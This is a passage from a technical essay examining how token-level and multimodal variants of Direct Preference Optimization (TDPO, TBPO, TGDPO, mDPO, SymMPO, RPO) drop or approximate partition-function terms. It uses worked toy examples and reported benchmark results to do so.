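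In the original 2024 experiments, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was 59.4 per cent accurate on Anthropic's dialogue data with DPO, 60.1 per cent with TDPO1 and 67.3 per cent with TDPO2. The entropy of its responses was 3.20 with DPO, 4.73 with TDPO1 and 4.92 with TDPO2. TDPO1, the version that follows from the theorem, made the responses more varied but barely improved accuracy. Most of the accuracy gain came with the modifications in TDPO2.

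### Leaving the term out and calling the result a bound

Yang, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference*, found the same leftover term in image diffusion models, where each action produces the next, slightly cleaner image. Judges compare finished images, but the derivation gives each step a reward between 0 and 1 and discounts later steps by γ, so early steps, which settle the picture's outline, count for more.

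Their one-step objective is even more short-sighted than TDPO's, because it uses the immediate reward of a step and ignores what follows. Each reward is again a log-ratio plus β log Z(s). (The paper calls the penalty strength C.) Write D for the discounted difference between the two chains' log-ratios and G for the corresponding difference between their partition terms:

G = β Σ_t γ^t [ log Z(s_t) on the preferred chain − log Z(s_t) on the other ].

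The Bradley–Terry probability of the recorded choice is σ(D + G). Yang and colleagues claim that G is never negative, so they minimise −log σ(D), which contains no partition functions. If their claim is right, the probability is at least σ(D), and this loss is an upper bound on the true negative log-likelihood.

For the rewards that the judges actually use, G can be negative. One example is a tree of the same shape as before, with rewards of 0.9 for both responses that begin with a, 1 for ba and 0 for bb. With β = γ = 1, this meets all the stated conditions on the rewards. People choose ba over aa with probability σ(0.1) = 0.525. But the partition function is 1.859 after b and 2.460 after a, so the preferred response has the smaller one, and the supposed lower bound, σ(D), is 0.594, which is above the true probability.

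Theorem 2.9 in the paper is consistent with this, because it states only that *some* adjusted reward, r(s, u) + Φ(s), puts the partition functions in the required order. Adding Φ(s) to every action at a state leaves the one-step policy unchanged, and a large enough Φ along the preferred chain always makes G positive. Unlike potential-based shaping, which adds Φ(s′) − Φ(s), this adjustment also changes the total reward and hence the probability being bounded. In the example, adding 0.28 to both rewards after b makes the two partition functions equal and σ(D) exact, but for judges who now choose ba over aa 59.4 per cent of the time.

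The same freedom to choose Φ would also prove the opposite inequality. A large Φ along the rejected chain makes G negative and turns σ(D) into an upper bound. Setting Φ(s) = −β log Z(s) makes every partition function equal to 1, so no bound is needed. This is the redefinition of rewards used in ADPO, and it requires the same assumption about the judges. The theorem doesn't need β to be at least 0.56. With rewards between 0 and 1, β log Z(s) also lies between 0 and 1 for any positive β, so a finite Φ is always enough.

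(The appendix also proves a special case without any adjustment, in which the reference model is deterministic on the recorded steps. The trained policy could then never depart from it, so there would be nothing to learn.)

Even where the ordering holds for the original rewards, minimising the bound is not guaranteed to recover the one-step policy. In our usual tree, the one-step policy for immediate rewards has D = 0.288 between aa and ba, and G supplies the other 1.099. If judges choose aa 80 per cent of the time, minimising the bound on this pair raises D to 1.386, because the bound omits G. The probability assigned to the recorded choice is at least σ(D), but the policy that maximises σ(D) is not the one-step policy.

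For text, that different policy has a better justification than the bound. With γ = 1, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss, whose minimum is the whole-response optimum. With γ below 1, it has the form that Shao and colleagues later derived exactly by discounting both the rewards and the penalty. Diffusion models need more care, because the two chains usually start from different random noise, so their initial soft values may differ.

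Yang and colleagues' model scored 30.09 on HPSv2, an image-quality benchmark, when trained with their discounted loss, and 29.04 when trained without the discount. This older result supports emphasising the early steps, but it doesn't test the bound, because both losses omit G.

A bound can also apply to the policy instead of the likelihood. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) weights each token's contribution to the KL penalty by attention, a measure of how strongly the model relates tokens to one another. It describes an exact solution as intractable without dynamic programming over tokens, and instead bounds how far the weighted optimum can lie from DPO's. The position-by-position identity for β_t would give an exact solution if each weight depended only on the prefix, but these weights are normalised over the whole response, so a token's weight can depend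 on later tokens. The bound is informative when the weights are nearly uniform, but it does not by itself establish that minimising the weighted loss reaches the weighted optimum.

### Matching ratios at each prefix

*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) recasts DPO as matching two ratios, the odds that people choose one response over the other and the odds implied by the model's log-ratios. For complete responses, the model's ratio contains no partition function because both responses share a prompt. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues apply the idea to single tokens in *TokenRatio* (ICML 2026), which introduces Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO).

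TBPO assumes that a Bradley–Terry comparison takes place at every position t, between the chosen response's next token at its prefix and the rejected response's next token at its own:

P_t = σ( S(s_w, u_w) − S(s_l, u_l) ).

The score S is either the reference model's Q, in TBPO-Q, or its advantage A, in TBPO-A. The target is TDPO's one-step policy π₁. Substituting the formulas for Q and A gives

π₁(u_w|s_w) / π₁(u_l|s_l) = [ π_ref(u_w|s_w) / π_ref(u_l|s_l) ] · [ P_t / (1 − P_t) ]^(1/β) · w_t.

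The factor w_t contains the terms that don't cancel. In TBPO-Q it is Z(s_l)/Z(s_w), and in TBPO-A it is the exponential of the forward KL at s_l minus the forward KL at s_w. The partition functions therefore remain in the ratio, combined into one number per position that has to be estimated. TBPO-Q adds a small network to the language model to predict log Z. TBPO-A estimates the KL terms from the reference model and the model being trained, much as TDPO computes them.

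Nguyen and colleagues compare the observed and modelled ratios using a *Bregman divergence*. For a strictly convex function h, this is the gap at one point between h and its tangent line at another, and it is zero only when the two points coincide. Different choices of h give different losses, including a logistic loss like DPO's. The final loss averages the gaps over positions up to the end of the shorter response, so the remaining tokens of the longer one contribute nothing.

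Theorem 4.3 states that, with sufficient model capacity, the policy that minimises the divergence is the one-step optimum. The proof also assumes that the data have full support, which, read literally, means that every pair of prefixes must occur with every pair of next tokens. A real dataset usually contains only one continuation of a prefix once two responses have diverged. If the chosen response wins there, a good token and a good prefix are equally good explanations, so the data cannot separate the token probabilities from w_t. This is a particular concern for TBPO-Q, because a preference dataset contains no values of Z for the added network to match.

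### Do the two scores describe the same judges?

Nguyen and colleagues explain the similar results of TBPO-Q and TBPO-A by saying that both approximate the same correction w_t. The tree shows that the corrections differ. For the second tokens of aa and ba, w_t is 1/3 with Q and 0.943 with A. The two scores also imply different preferences:

| Comparison of aa with ba | TBPO-Q | TBPO-A |
|---|---|---|
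| Probability that aa wins at the first token | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| Probability that aa wins at the second token | 0.8 | 0.586 |
| Sum of the log-odds | 2.426 | 1.386 |

Only the advantages add up to the true difference in reward. Adding up Q values counts the reward expected after token a twice, once when a is chosen and again when the reward arrives. The TBPO-A sum also fails to match the true difference if it stops at the end of the shorter response, because it leaves out the advantages of the longer response's remaining tokens.

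Both variants multiply the probabilities of the separate comparisons, as ADPO does, and have the same problem with the labels. If people choose aa over ba 80 per cent of the time, aa is the recorded winner at both positions in 80 per cent of the data, whereas TBPO-A's model requires 73.9 and 58.6 per cent. Taken alone, this pair would therefore double the total log-odds, as it does under ADPO. Nguyen and colleagues object that they do not merely copy the label to every token, since each comparison depends on its prefixes. The comparisons in the model do depend on their prefixes, but the loss at each position still takes its winner from the complete response. Their more modest description of TBPO, as a surrogate derived from response-level preferences, seems right.

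### What the TBPO experiments measured

Nguyen and colleagues trained two models on versions of the UltraFeedback preference dataset and averaged their scores over six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning:

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.59 | 63.82 |
| DPO | 59.30 | 66.24 |
| TDPO | 58.41 | 67.91 |
| TBPO-Q | 60.95 | 70.38 |
| TBPO-A | 60.73 | 70.50 |
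| TBPO with w_t fixed at 1 | not tested | 68.37 |

TBPO had the highest average on both models. Some of its largest gains over DPO were on GSM8K mathematics problems, where the score rose from 74.2 to 79.2 for the Llama model and from 34.9 to 39.3 for the Mistral model. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, TBPO-Q had win rates of 73 and 77 per cent against DPO under two judge models. When the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a tenth of the training pairs, TBPO's Llama averages fell to about 67.5, above DPO trained on clean data but slightly below TDPO.

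The last row of the table is the most useful for judging the derivation, because fixing w_t at 1 drops the leftover partition functions without justification. That loss still beat DPO by 2.1 points, and restoring the correction added about 2 more. The standard errors reported for the individual benchmarks imply an error of roughly half a point in each average, so the correction probably helps, but the gap between TBPO-Q and TBPO-A is well within the noise. The near tie between these two different corrections suggests that the benefit may come from adjusting for the prefix in some way, rather than from the particular adjustment that follows from the algebra. A loss that handles the partition function wrongly can evidently still outperform DPO, so a better benchmark score is not evidence that the term was removed correctly.

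## Dropping a term because it does not depend on the policy

TBPO removes the leftover term by fixing w_t at 1, but does not justify doing so. In *TGDPO*, Mingkang Zhu and colleagues argue that the leftover term δ cannot affect which policy is best because it does not contain the trained policy. Their proof is correct for one comparison, but the conclusion generally fails for a training loss, which averages over many comparisons.

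The method, also called TGDPO, is meant to bring token-level rewards into DPO. PPO can use a separate reward for every token, but DPO has no obvious place for one because its reward is the log-ratio itself. Zhu and colleagues therefore convert an existing token-level reward r̂ into a weight on each token's log-ratio.

### From the whole response to single tokens

The derivation starts from the whole-response objective and splits it into one term per token position. Under Theorem 4.1, the best value of the whole objective is at most the sum of the best values at the separate positions, because the whole objective uses one policy for all positions, while the bound allows a different policy for each.

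In the two-token tree, where exp(r) is 4, 2, 1 and 1 for aa, ab, ba and bb and the whole reward comes at the last token, the best value is 0.693. The first position adds nothing to the bound because the first token has no reward. The second adds log 3 = 1.099 because a policy optimised only for the second position can always choose the first token a without a penalty. The bound is therefore 1.099.

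The separate problems are still awkward because the policy determines which prefixes occur. Zhu and colleagues take the prefixes from the dataset instead, as TDPO does, and call this a relaxation. The resulting one-step objective has an exact solution but no longer gives an upper bound. If half the recorded prefixes at the second position are a and half are b, the separate best values add up to 0.549, less than the 0.693 they were supposed to bound. Theorem 4.1 motivates the one-step objective but does not show that solving it produces good complete responses.

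The next step adds the weights. Let f(s, u) be a positive number computed from r̂ for token u at prefix s. At each prefix, TGDPO maximises

Σ_u π(u|s) · [ r(s, u) / (β f(s, u)) − log( π(u|s) / π_ref(u|s) ) ].

The weight divides the reward and leaves the penalty alone. Weighting the penalty separately for each token would have given a problem with no simple formula, but this is the usual problem with a rescaled reward. Theorem 4.3 gives its solution and the reward expressed through it:

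π₁(u|s) = π_ref(u|s) · exp( r(s, u) / (β f(s, u)) ) / Z(s),

r(s, u) = f(s, u) · [ β log( π₁(u|s) / π_ref(u|s) ) + β log Z(s) ].

Adding up the tokens of each response and subtracting gives r_w − r_l = φ + δ. Here φ is the weighted sum of the chosen response's token log-ratios minus the same sum for the rejected response, and

δ = β Σ f log Z over the prefixes of y_w − β Σ f log Z over the prefixes of y_l.

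Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the recorded choice is σ(φ + δ). We can compute φ from two language models, but δ depends on the unknown rewards inside every Z(s).

The weights also mean that δ can include more than the leftover terms in earlier sections, because terms for shared prefixes no longer necessarily cancel. Even log Z at the prompt can remain, since it is multiplied by the weight of each response's first token, and those two weights can differ.

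### The theorem and its best case

Theorem 4.4 states that σ(φ + δ) and σ(φ) have the same maxima and the same ascent directions. (An ascent direction is a small change to the policy that raises the function.) The proof uses the slope of the logistic function, σ′. Since δ does not depend on the trained policy, the gradients of the two functions are

σ′(φ + δ) · ∇φ and σ′(φ) · ∇φ.

σ′ is always positive, so the gradients point the same way and are zero at the same policies. And because σ is increasing, a policy that gives the recorded choice a higher probability than another policy does so with or without δ. Zhu and colleagues then redefine the preference probability as σ(φ) and minimise the average of −log σ(φ).

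This argument has some merit. In gradient descent, one pair contributes σ(−φ − δ) · ∇φ to the update if the loss includes δ, and σ(−φ) · ∇φ if it does not. Leaving out δ therefore changes the size of each pair's contribution but not its direction.

Suppose that each pair has one recorded choice, as in most preference datasets, and that the model is flexible enough to put every chosen response arbitrarily far ahead of the rejected one. Both losses can then approach zero, but only if φ grows without limit for every pair, whatever finite values δ takes. This case is relevant to TGDPO because Zhu and colleagues assume that language models have enough parameters to match the one-step solution at every prefix.

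But in this case neither loss has a minimising policy to preserve. Each keeps falling as the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero, while the policy in Theorem 4.3 gives them all positive probability. The trained model therefore depends on when training stops and how much each pair has influenced the updates by then, and δ affects that influence.

### One comparison and an average of many

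The calculations below are not from the paper. Suppose that 70 per cent of judges prefer y₁ to y₂ and that δ = 1. (If y₂ is the recorded winner, φ and δ both change sign.) With δ in the loss, the best φ satisfies σ(φ + 1) = 0.7, so φ = −0.153. The policy should therefore move slightly towards y₂, because δ alone predicts that 73 per cent of judges will choose y₁. Without δ, the best φ is 0.847, which moves the policy towards y₁ instead.

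The theorem holds for each record in this example. Records in which y₁ won pull φ up, and the others pull it down, whether or not the loss contains δ. At φ = 0 without δ, the upward pull is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and the downward pull is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. With δ = 1, they are 0.188 and 0.219, so the net pull is downward instead of upward. The same conflict arises without disagreement between judges if two pairs with one label each need opposite changes to a shared parameter.

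The three-response example shows what this does to a whole policy. Treat A, B and C as single tokens, with their usual rewards of 0, 0.693 and 1.386 and β = 1, and give them weights of 1, 0.8 and 1.2. Z is then 1.848, and δ for C against B is (1.2 − 0.8) · log 1.848 = 0.246, more than a third of the true difference in reward. With unlimited comparisons of all three pairs, the two losses lead to these policies:

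| Response | Weight | Loss with δ (Theorem 4.3) | Loss without δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.270 | 0.275 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.386 | 0.338 |
| C | 1.2 | 0.344 | 0.386 |

The loss with δ makes B the most likely response, and the loss without it makes C the most likely. Omitting δ is an improvement here under the original, unweighted objective, because that objective's optimum is 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421. But the resulting policy is not the one the derivation was meant to produce.

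Something similar happens when all the weights are 1. In the two-token tree, as with the bound for diffusion models, dropping δ = 1.099 raises the fitted φ for *aa* against *ba* from 0.288 to 1.386. Across all pairs, dropping the term raises the probability that a response starts with *a* from 0.5 to 0.75, and the policy becomes the whole-response optimum.

This is expected, since TGDPO's loss with equal weights is the DPO loss. Zhu and colleagues present this as evidence that their framework recovers DPO, but it recovers only the loss. In their derivation, the loss optimises each token for its immediate reward, but the exact token-level derivation shows that it optimises the whole response.

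### Inside and outside the logistic function

DPO's derivation of the optimal policy also drops a term, β log Z(x), because it does not depend on the policy. Dropping it is valid there because the term is only added to the objective, so it shifts every policy's value by the same amount and the best policy stays the same.

In the preference loss, δ is inside the curved function log σ, so adding it changes the slope of the loss and therefore the relative weight of each pair in the gradient. If the loss were linear in φ, δ would drop out of the gradient exactly. A small δ does little harm, because it changes a pair's weight by at most |δ|/4. At φ = 0, for example, δ = 0.1 lowers the weight from 0.5 to 0.475.

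DPO removes Z from its preference loss using a different property, that Z is the same for both responses and so cancels when they are compared. Shifts that depend on the prefix add up along each response, and the totals usually differ because the responses pass through different prefixes. That difference affects the comparison, so if the loss leaves it out, the fitted policy has to compensate for it.

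Nguyen and colleagues explain that TBPO includes the correction w_t because the chosen response's prefix may already be better than the rejected response's. In that case, omitting the term would give the next token credit for an advantage that came from earlier tokens.

### What else the argument would remove

The reference model's probabilities do not depend on the trained policy either. In the ordinary DPO loss, we could collect them into a term

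δ = β log π_ref(y_l|x) − β log π_ref(y_w|x)

and delete it by the reasoning of Theorem 4.4. DPO would then need no reference model. For a single comparison that is harmless, but with enough comparisons of A, B and C at β = 1, the fitted policy would change from 0.263, 0.316 and 0.421 to 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7.

Zhu and colleagues make this move in an appendix showing how their framework covers other methods. To obtain SimPO, they set each token's weight to one over the length of the response, then replace the reference model's terms with a fixed margin γ. To obtain R-DPO, a variant that discourages long answers, they add a multiple of the difference in length. They justify both changes by saying that a term independent of the policy does not move the maximum.

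R-DPO's added term has the same form as the correction for a length penalty in the reward, and omitting that correction removes the penalty from the trained policy. R-DPO would have no effect on length if adding the term made no difference. The paper's own SimPO baselines use margins from 0.5 to 3.0, chosen by a grid search that would have little point if the margin did not matter.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes methods of this kind as one loss, −log σ(r_w − r_l − γ₀), where γ₀ is the margin. Experiments also provide evidence that such a margin changes the result. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset that grows with the difference between the two responses' quality scores. The offset does not depend on the policy, and setting it to zero gives DPO.

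They trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews positively and compared the runs on reward and divergence from the initial model. With 5,000 and with 10,000 preference pairs, all the runs that no other run beat on both measures used the offset. With 7,500 pairs, two thirds of them did. If the offset left the trained policy unchanged, DPO without it should have produced about as many of these runs.

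Zhu and colleagues also say that removing δ does not affect the preference order of the two responses. Theorem 4.4 does not establish this, because it compares two policies on one pair. For φ = −0.153 and δ = 1, removing δ lowers the probability that y₁ wins from 0.7 to 0.46, which changes the predicted winner.

### When policy-independence is enough

Theorem 4.4 is enough to decide which of two policies makes a single recorded choice more probable. It is also enough for a loss that is linear in φ, where δ becomes an added constant. If δ is zero for every pair, subtraction has already cancelled the term and there is nothing left to drop. This happens, for example, when the responses in each pair differ only in their last token and all the weights are equal.

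One could instead assume from the start that judges choose with probability σ(φ). When both responses use the same weight function, this is the repair ADPO uses, subtracting β f(s, u) log Z(s) from every token's reward. This repair changes the assumption about how people choose, so it does not follow from Theorem 4.4.

*TGDPO* appeared in the ICML 2025 proceedings. No published review or reply seems to address the step from one comparison to the average loss.

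### The weights TGDPO uses

Zhu and colleagues first train a separate model with DPO and use its token log-ratios as r̂. The weights are 1 + α r̂ for tokens in the chosen response and 1 − α r̂ for tokens in the rejected one, where α is a positive constant. Tokens with a higher r̂ therefore count for more in chosen responses and for less in rejected ones.

A positive weight below 1 still pushes up the probability of a token in the chosen response, only less strongly, although the paper says that such a token will progressively lose probability if the first model made it less likely than the reference model did. The weights are positive only if α is small enough. The setting for Llama 3.2 3B uses α = 2 and a first model trained with β = 0.1, which makes the weight negative for any token in the chosen response that the first model made more than 148 times less likely than the reference model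 did.

Using different weights for chosen and rejected responses creates a further difficulty, because the reward of a token now depends on whether its response won. Let ℓ_t be the log-ratio of token t under the model in training. Multiplying out the weights, which the paper does not do, gives

φ = s_w − s_l + α Σ r̂_t ℓ_t,

where the sum runs over the tokens of both responses. The first two terms are DPO's. The sum stays the same if we swap the labels, so it carries no information about which response people preferred. It rewards the new policy for departing from the reference model in the same direction as the first model did, token by token, in both responses.

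As a result, σ(φ) is not a proper preference model. Suppose that the first model and the model in training have both reached the whole-response optimum of the tree, and that α = 0.5. The formula then gives aa a probability of 0.852 of beating ba, and ba a probability of 0.265 of beating aa. These add up to 1.117 instead of 1. The assumption that judges choose with probability σ(φ) therefore cannot justify the practical version of TGDPO, even though it works for a single weight function.

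Adding the extra sum to a loss may well still be useful, because it copies a trained model's scores for individual tokens, but the justification has to come from experiments.

### What the experiments measured

Zhu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Each model generated five responses to every prompt from the UltraFeedback dataset. The reward model ArmoRM ranked them, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked became the chosen and rejected responses. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers repeated the procedure with another reward model, PairRM. The table gives win rates, in per cent, against versions of GPT-4.

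| Model and ranking | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, TGDPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, TGDPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 | 43.9 | 30.4 | 34.3 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 42.5 | 36.2 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 | 35.8 | 23.2 | 25.4 | 29.4 | 36.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 | 43.0 | 26.4 | 30.7 | 43.1 | 46.9 |

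TGDPO beat DPO in eleven of the twelve comparisons. DPO won only on MT-Bench with Llama 3 8B and ArmoRM, where it also had the higher average score (8.2 against 7.9). MT-Bench has only 80 questions with two turns each, so the gap in win rate amounts to about two judgements, and the paper gives no margins of error. SimPO scored below DPO in all twelve comparisons.

TDPO's results were mostly close to DPO's, but this was a weak test of TDPO because Zhu and colleagues set the scale of its KL correction to 0.01, while the original TDPO experiments mostly used 0.5.

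The choice of the first model made a large difference in another experiment, which started from a version of Llama 3 8B without preference training. On AlpacaEval 2, TGDPO scored 12.8 per cent with weights from the DPO model and 26.9 per cent with weights from the SimPO model. DPO itself scored 9.9 per cent and SimPO 16.4 per cent.

For Llama 3 8B with PairRM, however, TGDPO's score depended little on which DPO model supplied its weights. The DPO model trained with β = 0.1 scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2, and the one trained with β = 0.01 scored 41.7. TGDPO scored 42.8 with weights from the first and 43.9 with weights from the second.

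I find the size of the last gain puzzling. In this setting, TGDPO scored 9.1 points more than DPO with the same β of 0.1. But α was 0.5 and the first model's β was 0.01, so even a token that the first model had made 100 times less likely would have a weight of 0.977 in a chosen response. If the code follows the printed formula, almost all the weights were very close to 1. The label-independent sum might explain the gain, because its small terms can add up over hundreds of tokens, but the paper has no experiment that isolates its effect.

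Zhu and colleagues also trained this model until the loss stopped falling:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.6 | 21.4 |
| DPO, default settings | 41.7 | 30.4 |
| DPO, trained to convergence | 30.7 | 17.9 |
| SimPO, default settings | 39.8 | 28.7 |
| SimPO, trained to convergence | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| TGDPO, trained to convergence | 43.9 | 34.3 |

A larger α made the loss converge sooner. The researchers evaluated the model after one epoch for α = 0.5, after 60 steps for α = 1 and after 50 steps for α = 2, and its AlpacaEval 2 score stayed between 42.5 and 43.9. Not having to search for a stopping point is a practical advantage, but convergence may mean different things for these losses, because TGDPO can lower its loss by increasing the label-independent sum without moving the chosen and rejected responses further apart.

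Neither these results nor the benchmark scores test Theorem 4.4. A test would require training the same weighted model with and without δ, and nobody can compute δ for a real language model. A comparison with DPO changes the weights, adds a second trained model and, in some settings, changes β. A small problem like the one with A, B and C would be a more direct test, because one can calculate every partition function and check which policy each loss produces.

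### Weighting the whole response at once

Other methods choose their token weights differently. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* combines a gradient-based measure with a bell-shaped curve. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* is more relevant to the partition function because its derivation works with the whole response. It adds up the weighted token log-probabilities and treats the total as the log-probability of the response under a new, weighted distribution. Each prompt then has one partition function, which cancels by subtraction.

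The objective averages over responses drawn from the policy rather than from the weighted distribution, so the usual proof no longer shows that the formula is optimal. The paper therefore calls the solution "near optimal". This derivation has no leftover term like TGDPO's δ, but its solution is only approximate, while TGDPO's formula solves its one-step problem exactly.

The weights are also a problem, because the sum in Z(x) requires one fixed set of weights for each possible response. The weights come from the reference model's attention when it compares the two responses, so the same response can have different weights when it is paired with different responses.

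The paper bounds the error of the approximation using the largest departure from equal weights. In one of its two training sets, chosen responses averaged 269 tokens, and the heaviest token carried 12.4 per cent of the weight on average, about 33 times an equal share. The bound is on total variation distance, which never exceeds 1, so it is informative only when it is below 1. With weights this uneven and responses this long, that requires every token's probability to be within about 0.003 per cent of the reference model's. A model that had learned anything from its preference data would differ by far more than that.

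## Pairs that do not share the same context

So far, both responses in a pair have answered the same prompt. Some methods instead compare answers to different prompts, or score one answer under two images, and an agent that uses tools may see different information after its first step. The partition function depends on the whole context, which is everything the response is conditioned on. For a response y₁ in context c₁ and a response y₂ in context c₂, with log-ratios s₁ and s₂, subtraction gives

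r(c₁, y₁) − r(c₂, y₂) = s₁ − s₂ + β log Z(c₁) − β log Z(c₂).

With β = 1 and partition functions of 1.9 and 1.2, the remainder is 0.642 − 0.182 = 0.460.

Let A, B and C answer one prompt, as before, and let H and J answer another. The reference model gives H and J probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and exp(r) is 1 for H and 2 for J, so Z is 1.2. B and J have the same reward, so judges should choose each half the time. But their log-ratios are 0.051 and 0.511 when both policies are optimal, so a loss that omits the remainder gives B only a 39 per cent chance of winning. Training on that loss then moves the policies away from the optimum.

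The table shows where this leads with unlimited comparisons, when every answer to the first prompt meets every answer to the second equally often.

| Response | Reward | Best policy | Fitted without the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.263 | 0.286 |
| B | 0.693 | 0.316 | 0.329 |
| C | 1.386 | 0.421 | 0.385 |
| H | 0 | 0.667 | 0.745 |
| J | 0.693 | 0.333 | 0.255 |

A perfect fit would require every log-ratio to equal the reward minus a single constant shared by both prompts. But probabilities add up to one only if the constant is 0.642 for the first prompt and 0.182 for the second, so the fit is a compromise. This compromise also distorts comparisons within a prompt. People prefer J to H two thirds of the time, but the fitted policy predicts 58 per cent. Adding ordinary same-prompt pairs would reduce the distortion but not remove it.

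### One answer under two images

Models that answer questions about images often rely on the question and ignore the image. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3-billion-parameter model, with DPO on 10,000 image preferences, then repeated the training with every image removed. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, a test of *hallucination*, which here means describing things the image does not show.

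Their remedy adds a loss in which only the image differs. It scores the chosen answer y under the original image m and under an altered image m′, made by randomly cropping up to 20 per cent of the original:

−log σ( s(y | m, x) − s(y | m′, x) ).

This has the form of the DPO loss, but it omits β log Z(m, x) − β log Z(m′, x).

Omitting the partition functions can teach the model something false. Suppose a question asks the colour of a cup, and the reference model gives "red" and "blue" equal probability whatever the image. The original image shows a red cup, and exp(r) is 4 for "red" and 1 for "blue". The crop removes the cup, so exp(r) is 1 for both answers. With β = 1, the best policy gives "red" a probability of 80 per cent for the original and 50 per cent for the crop. The true difference in reward for "red" is log 4, or about 1.386. The log-ratios differ by only 0.470, and the remaining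 0.916 is the log of the ratio between the partition functions, 2.5 and 1.

If judges say that "red" suits the original picture better 80 per cent of the time, minimising the loss without the remainder raises the difference in log-ratios to 1.386. When this loss is combined with ordinary comparisons on the original, the total is lowest when the model answers "red" 80 per cent of the time for the original and "blue" 80 per cent of the time for a picture with no cup. In mDPO's data the original picture is always preferred, which pushes the two log-ratios even further apart.

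The extra loss helped in practice. Bunny scored 2.28 out of six on MMHalBench after DPO and 2.96 after mDPO, and the share of its answers with hallucinations fell from 56 to 42 per cent. After mDPO without the image comparison, it scored 2.36. Real questions have many possible answers, so making one answer less likely when the image is cropped does not necessarily make a particular wrong answer more likely. The loss is a reasonable way to make answers depend on the image, but it does not follow from the KL-penalised objective.

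### A symmetric repair

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* that mDPO and several similar methods drop the two partition functions without justification. They show that dropping them changes each pair's weight in training, which can change the fitted policy, as it did with TGDPO.

Their method, SymMPO, finds a second image m′ that resembles the first and obtains a correct answer y′ to the same question about it. It then makes two comparisons, each under a single image:

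−log σ( s(y | m, x) − s(y′ | m, x) ) − log σ( s(y′ | m′, x) − s(y | m′, x) ).

Z(m, x) cancels inside the first σ, and Z(m′, x) cancels inside the second. In the cup example, m′ might show a blue cup. The model would learn to prefer "red" for m and "blue" for m′, and both would be ordinary DPO comparisons.

Two other terms in SymMPO do not come from this derivation. One penalises the squared gap between the two preference margins, on the assumption that similar images should produce similar margins. Its partition functions cancel, but the assumption may be wrong. The other, an anchor taken from mDPO, rewards the model for making a correct answer more likely than the reference model does. It scores a single response, so its partition function does not cancel.

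Liu and colleagues trained DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on the same 21,400 image-question pairs, with β set to 0.1 and the same number of epochs for each. One model described each image. Another sorted the claims in sampled answers by whether they matched the description, then used the sorted claims to write good and bad answers. The base models were the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5.

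| Measure | DPO 7B | mDPO 7B | SymMPO 7B | DPO 13B | mDPO 13B | SymMPO 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench accuracy, % | 40.2 | 42.8 | 44.3 | 39.5 | 39.9 | 44.6 |
| AMBER accuracy, % | 71.3 | 80.6 | 82.6 | 69.2 | 83.8 | 84.9 |
| MMHal-Bench answers with hallucinations, % | 49.0 | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 39.6 |
| Object-HalBench answers with hallucinations, % | 12.9 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 15.4 | 20.9 | 20.4 |

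SymMPO beat mDPO in every row, but DPO did best on Object-HalBench, which tests detailed descriptions. Liu and colleagues attribute DPO's lead there to their training captions, which focus on objects and overall scenes.

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the partition function, because SymMPO also has correct answers for the second images, which mDPO lacks. Some of the differences may be noise. MMHal-Bench uses only 96 images, so the gap of 7.3 points between mDPO and SymMPO on the smaller model amounts to seven answers. Removing the margin penalty, which has a weight of only 0.0001, raised the same rate from 42.7 to 54.2 per cent, a larger increase than removing the symmetric comparisons caused. SymMPO did worse than mDPO when the second image was black, since a black image has no meaningful correct answer.

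### Answers to different questions

In *Relative Preference Optimization*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024) compare each chosen response in a training batch with every rejected response, including those to other prompts. They write out the partition functions for both prompts and then drop them. They justify this by giving more weight to pairs whose prompts are similar in meaning. They argue that similar prompts should have similar partition functions, and that pairs with dissimilar prompts have too little weight to matter.

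The first half of this argument is doubtful, because Z depends on how well the reference model answers as well as on the subject. Take two similar arithmetic questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model gets the first right 90 per cent of the time and the second 10 per cent, then at β = 0.1, the value Yin and colleagues use, the two β log Z terms differ by 0.22, over a fifth of the reward for a correct answer. (The appendix also puts Z where the formula has log Z, which would turn our remainder of 0.46 into 0.7.) A small weight reduces a pair's influence, but it shrinks the remainder and the log-ratios by the same factor, so the pair is no more accurate.

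With Mistral 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, DPO won 72.3 per cent of comparisons against the dataset's preferred responses. Adding cross-prompt pairs reduced this to 68.4 per cent when all pairs had equal weight, but raised it to 78.5 per cent when they were weighted by prompt similarity. The partition-function term that doesn't cancel could explain why equal weights did badly, but so could the labels, because nobody had judged the cross-prompt pairs. The method assumes that a response preferred for its own prompt is also better than a rejected response to another prompt. The weights sit inside σ and add up to one across the batch, so they also lower the effective β for same-prompt pairs. In a batch of eight, the effective β for a prompt's own pair falls by about half if the other seven prompts are unrelated. Yin and colleagues list the assumption of a constant Z among their limitations.

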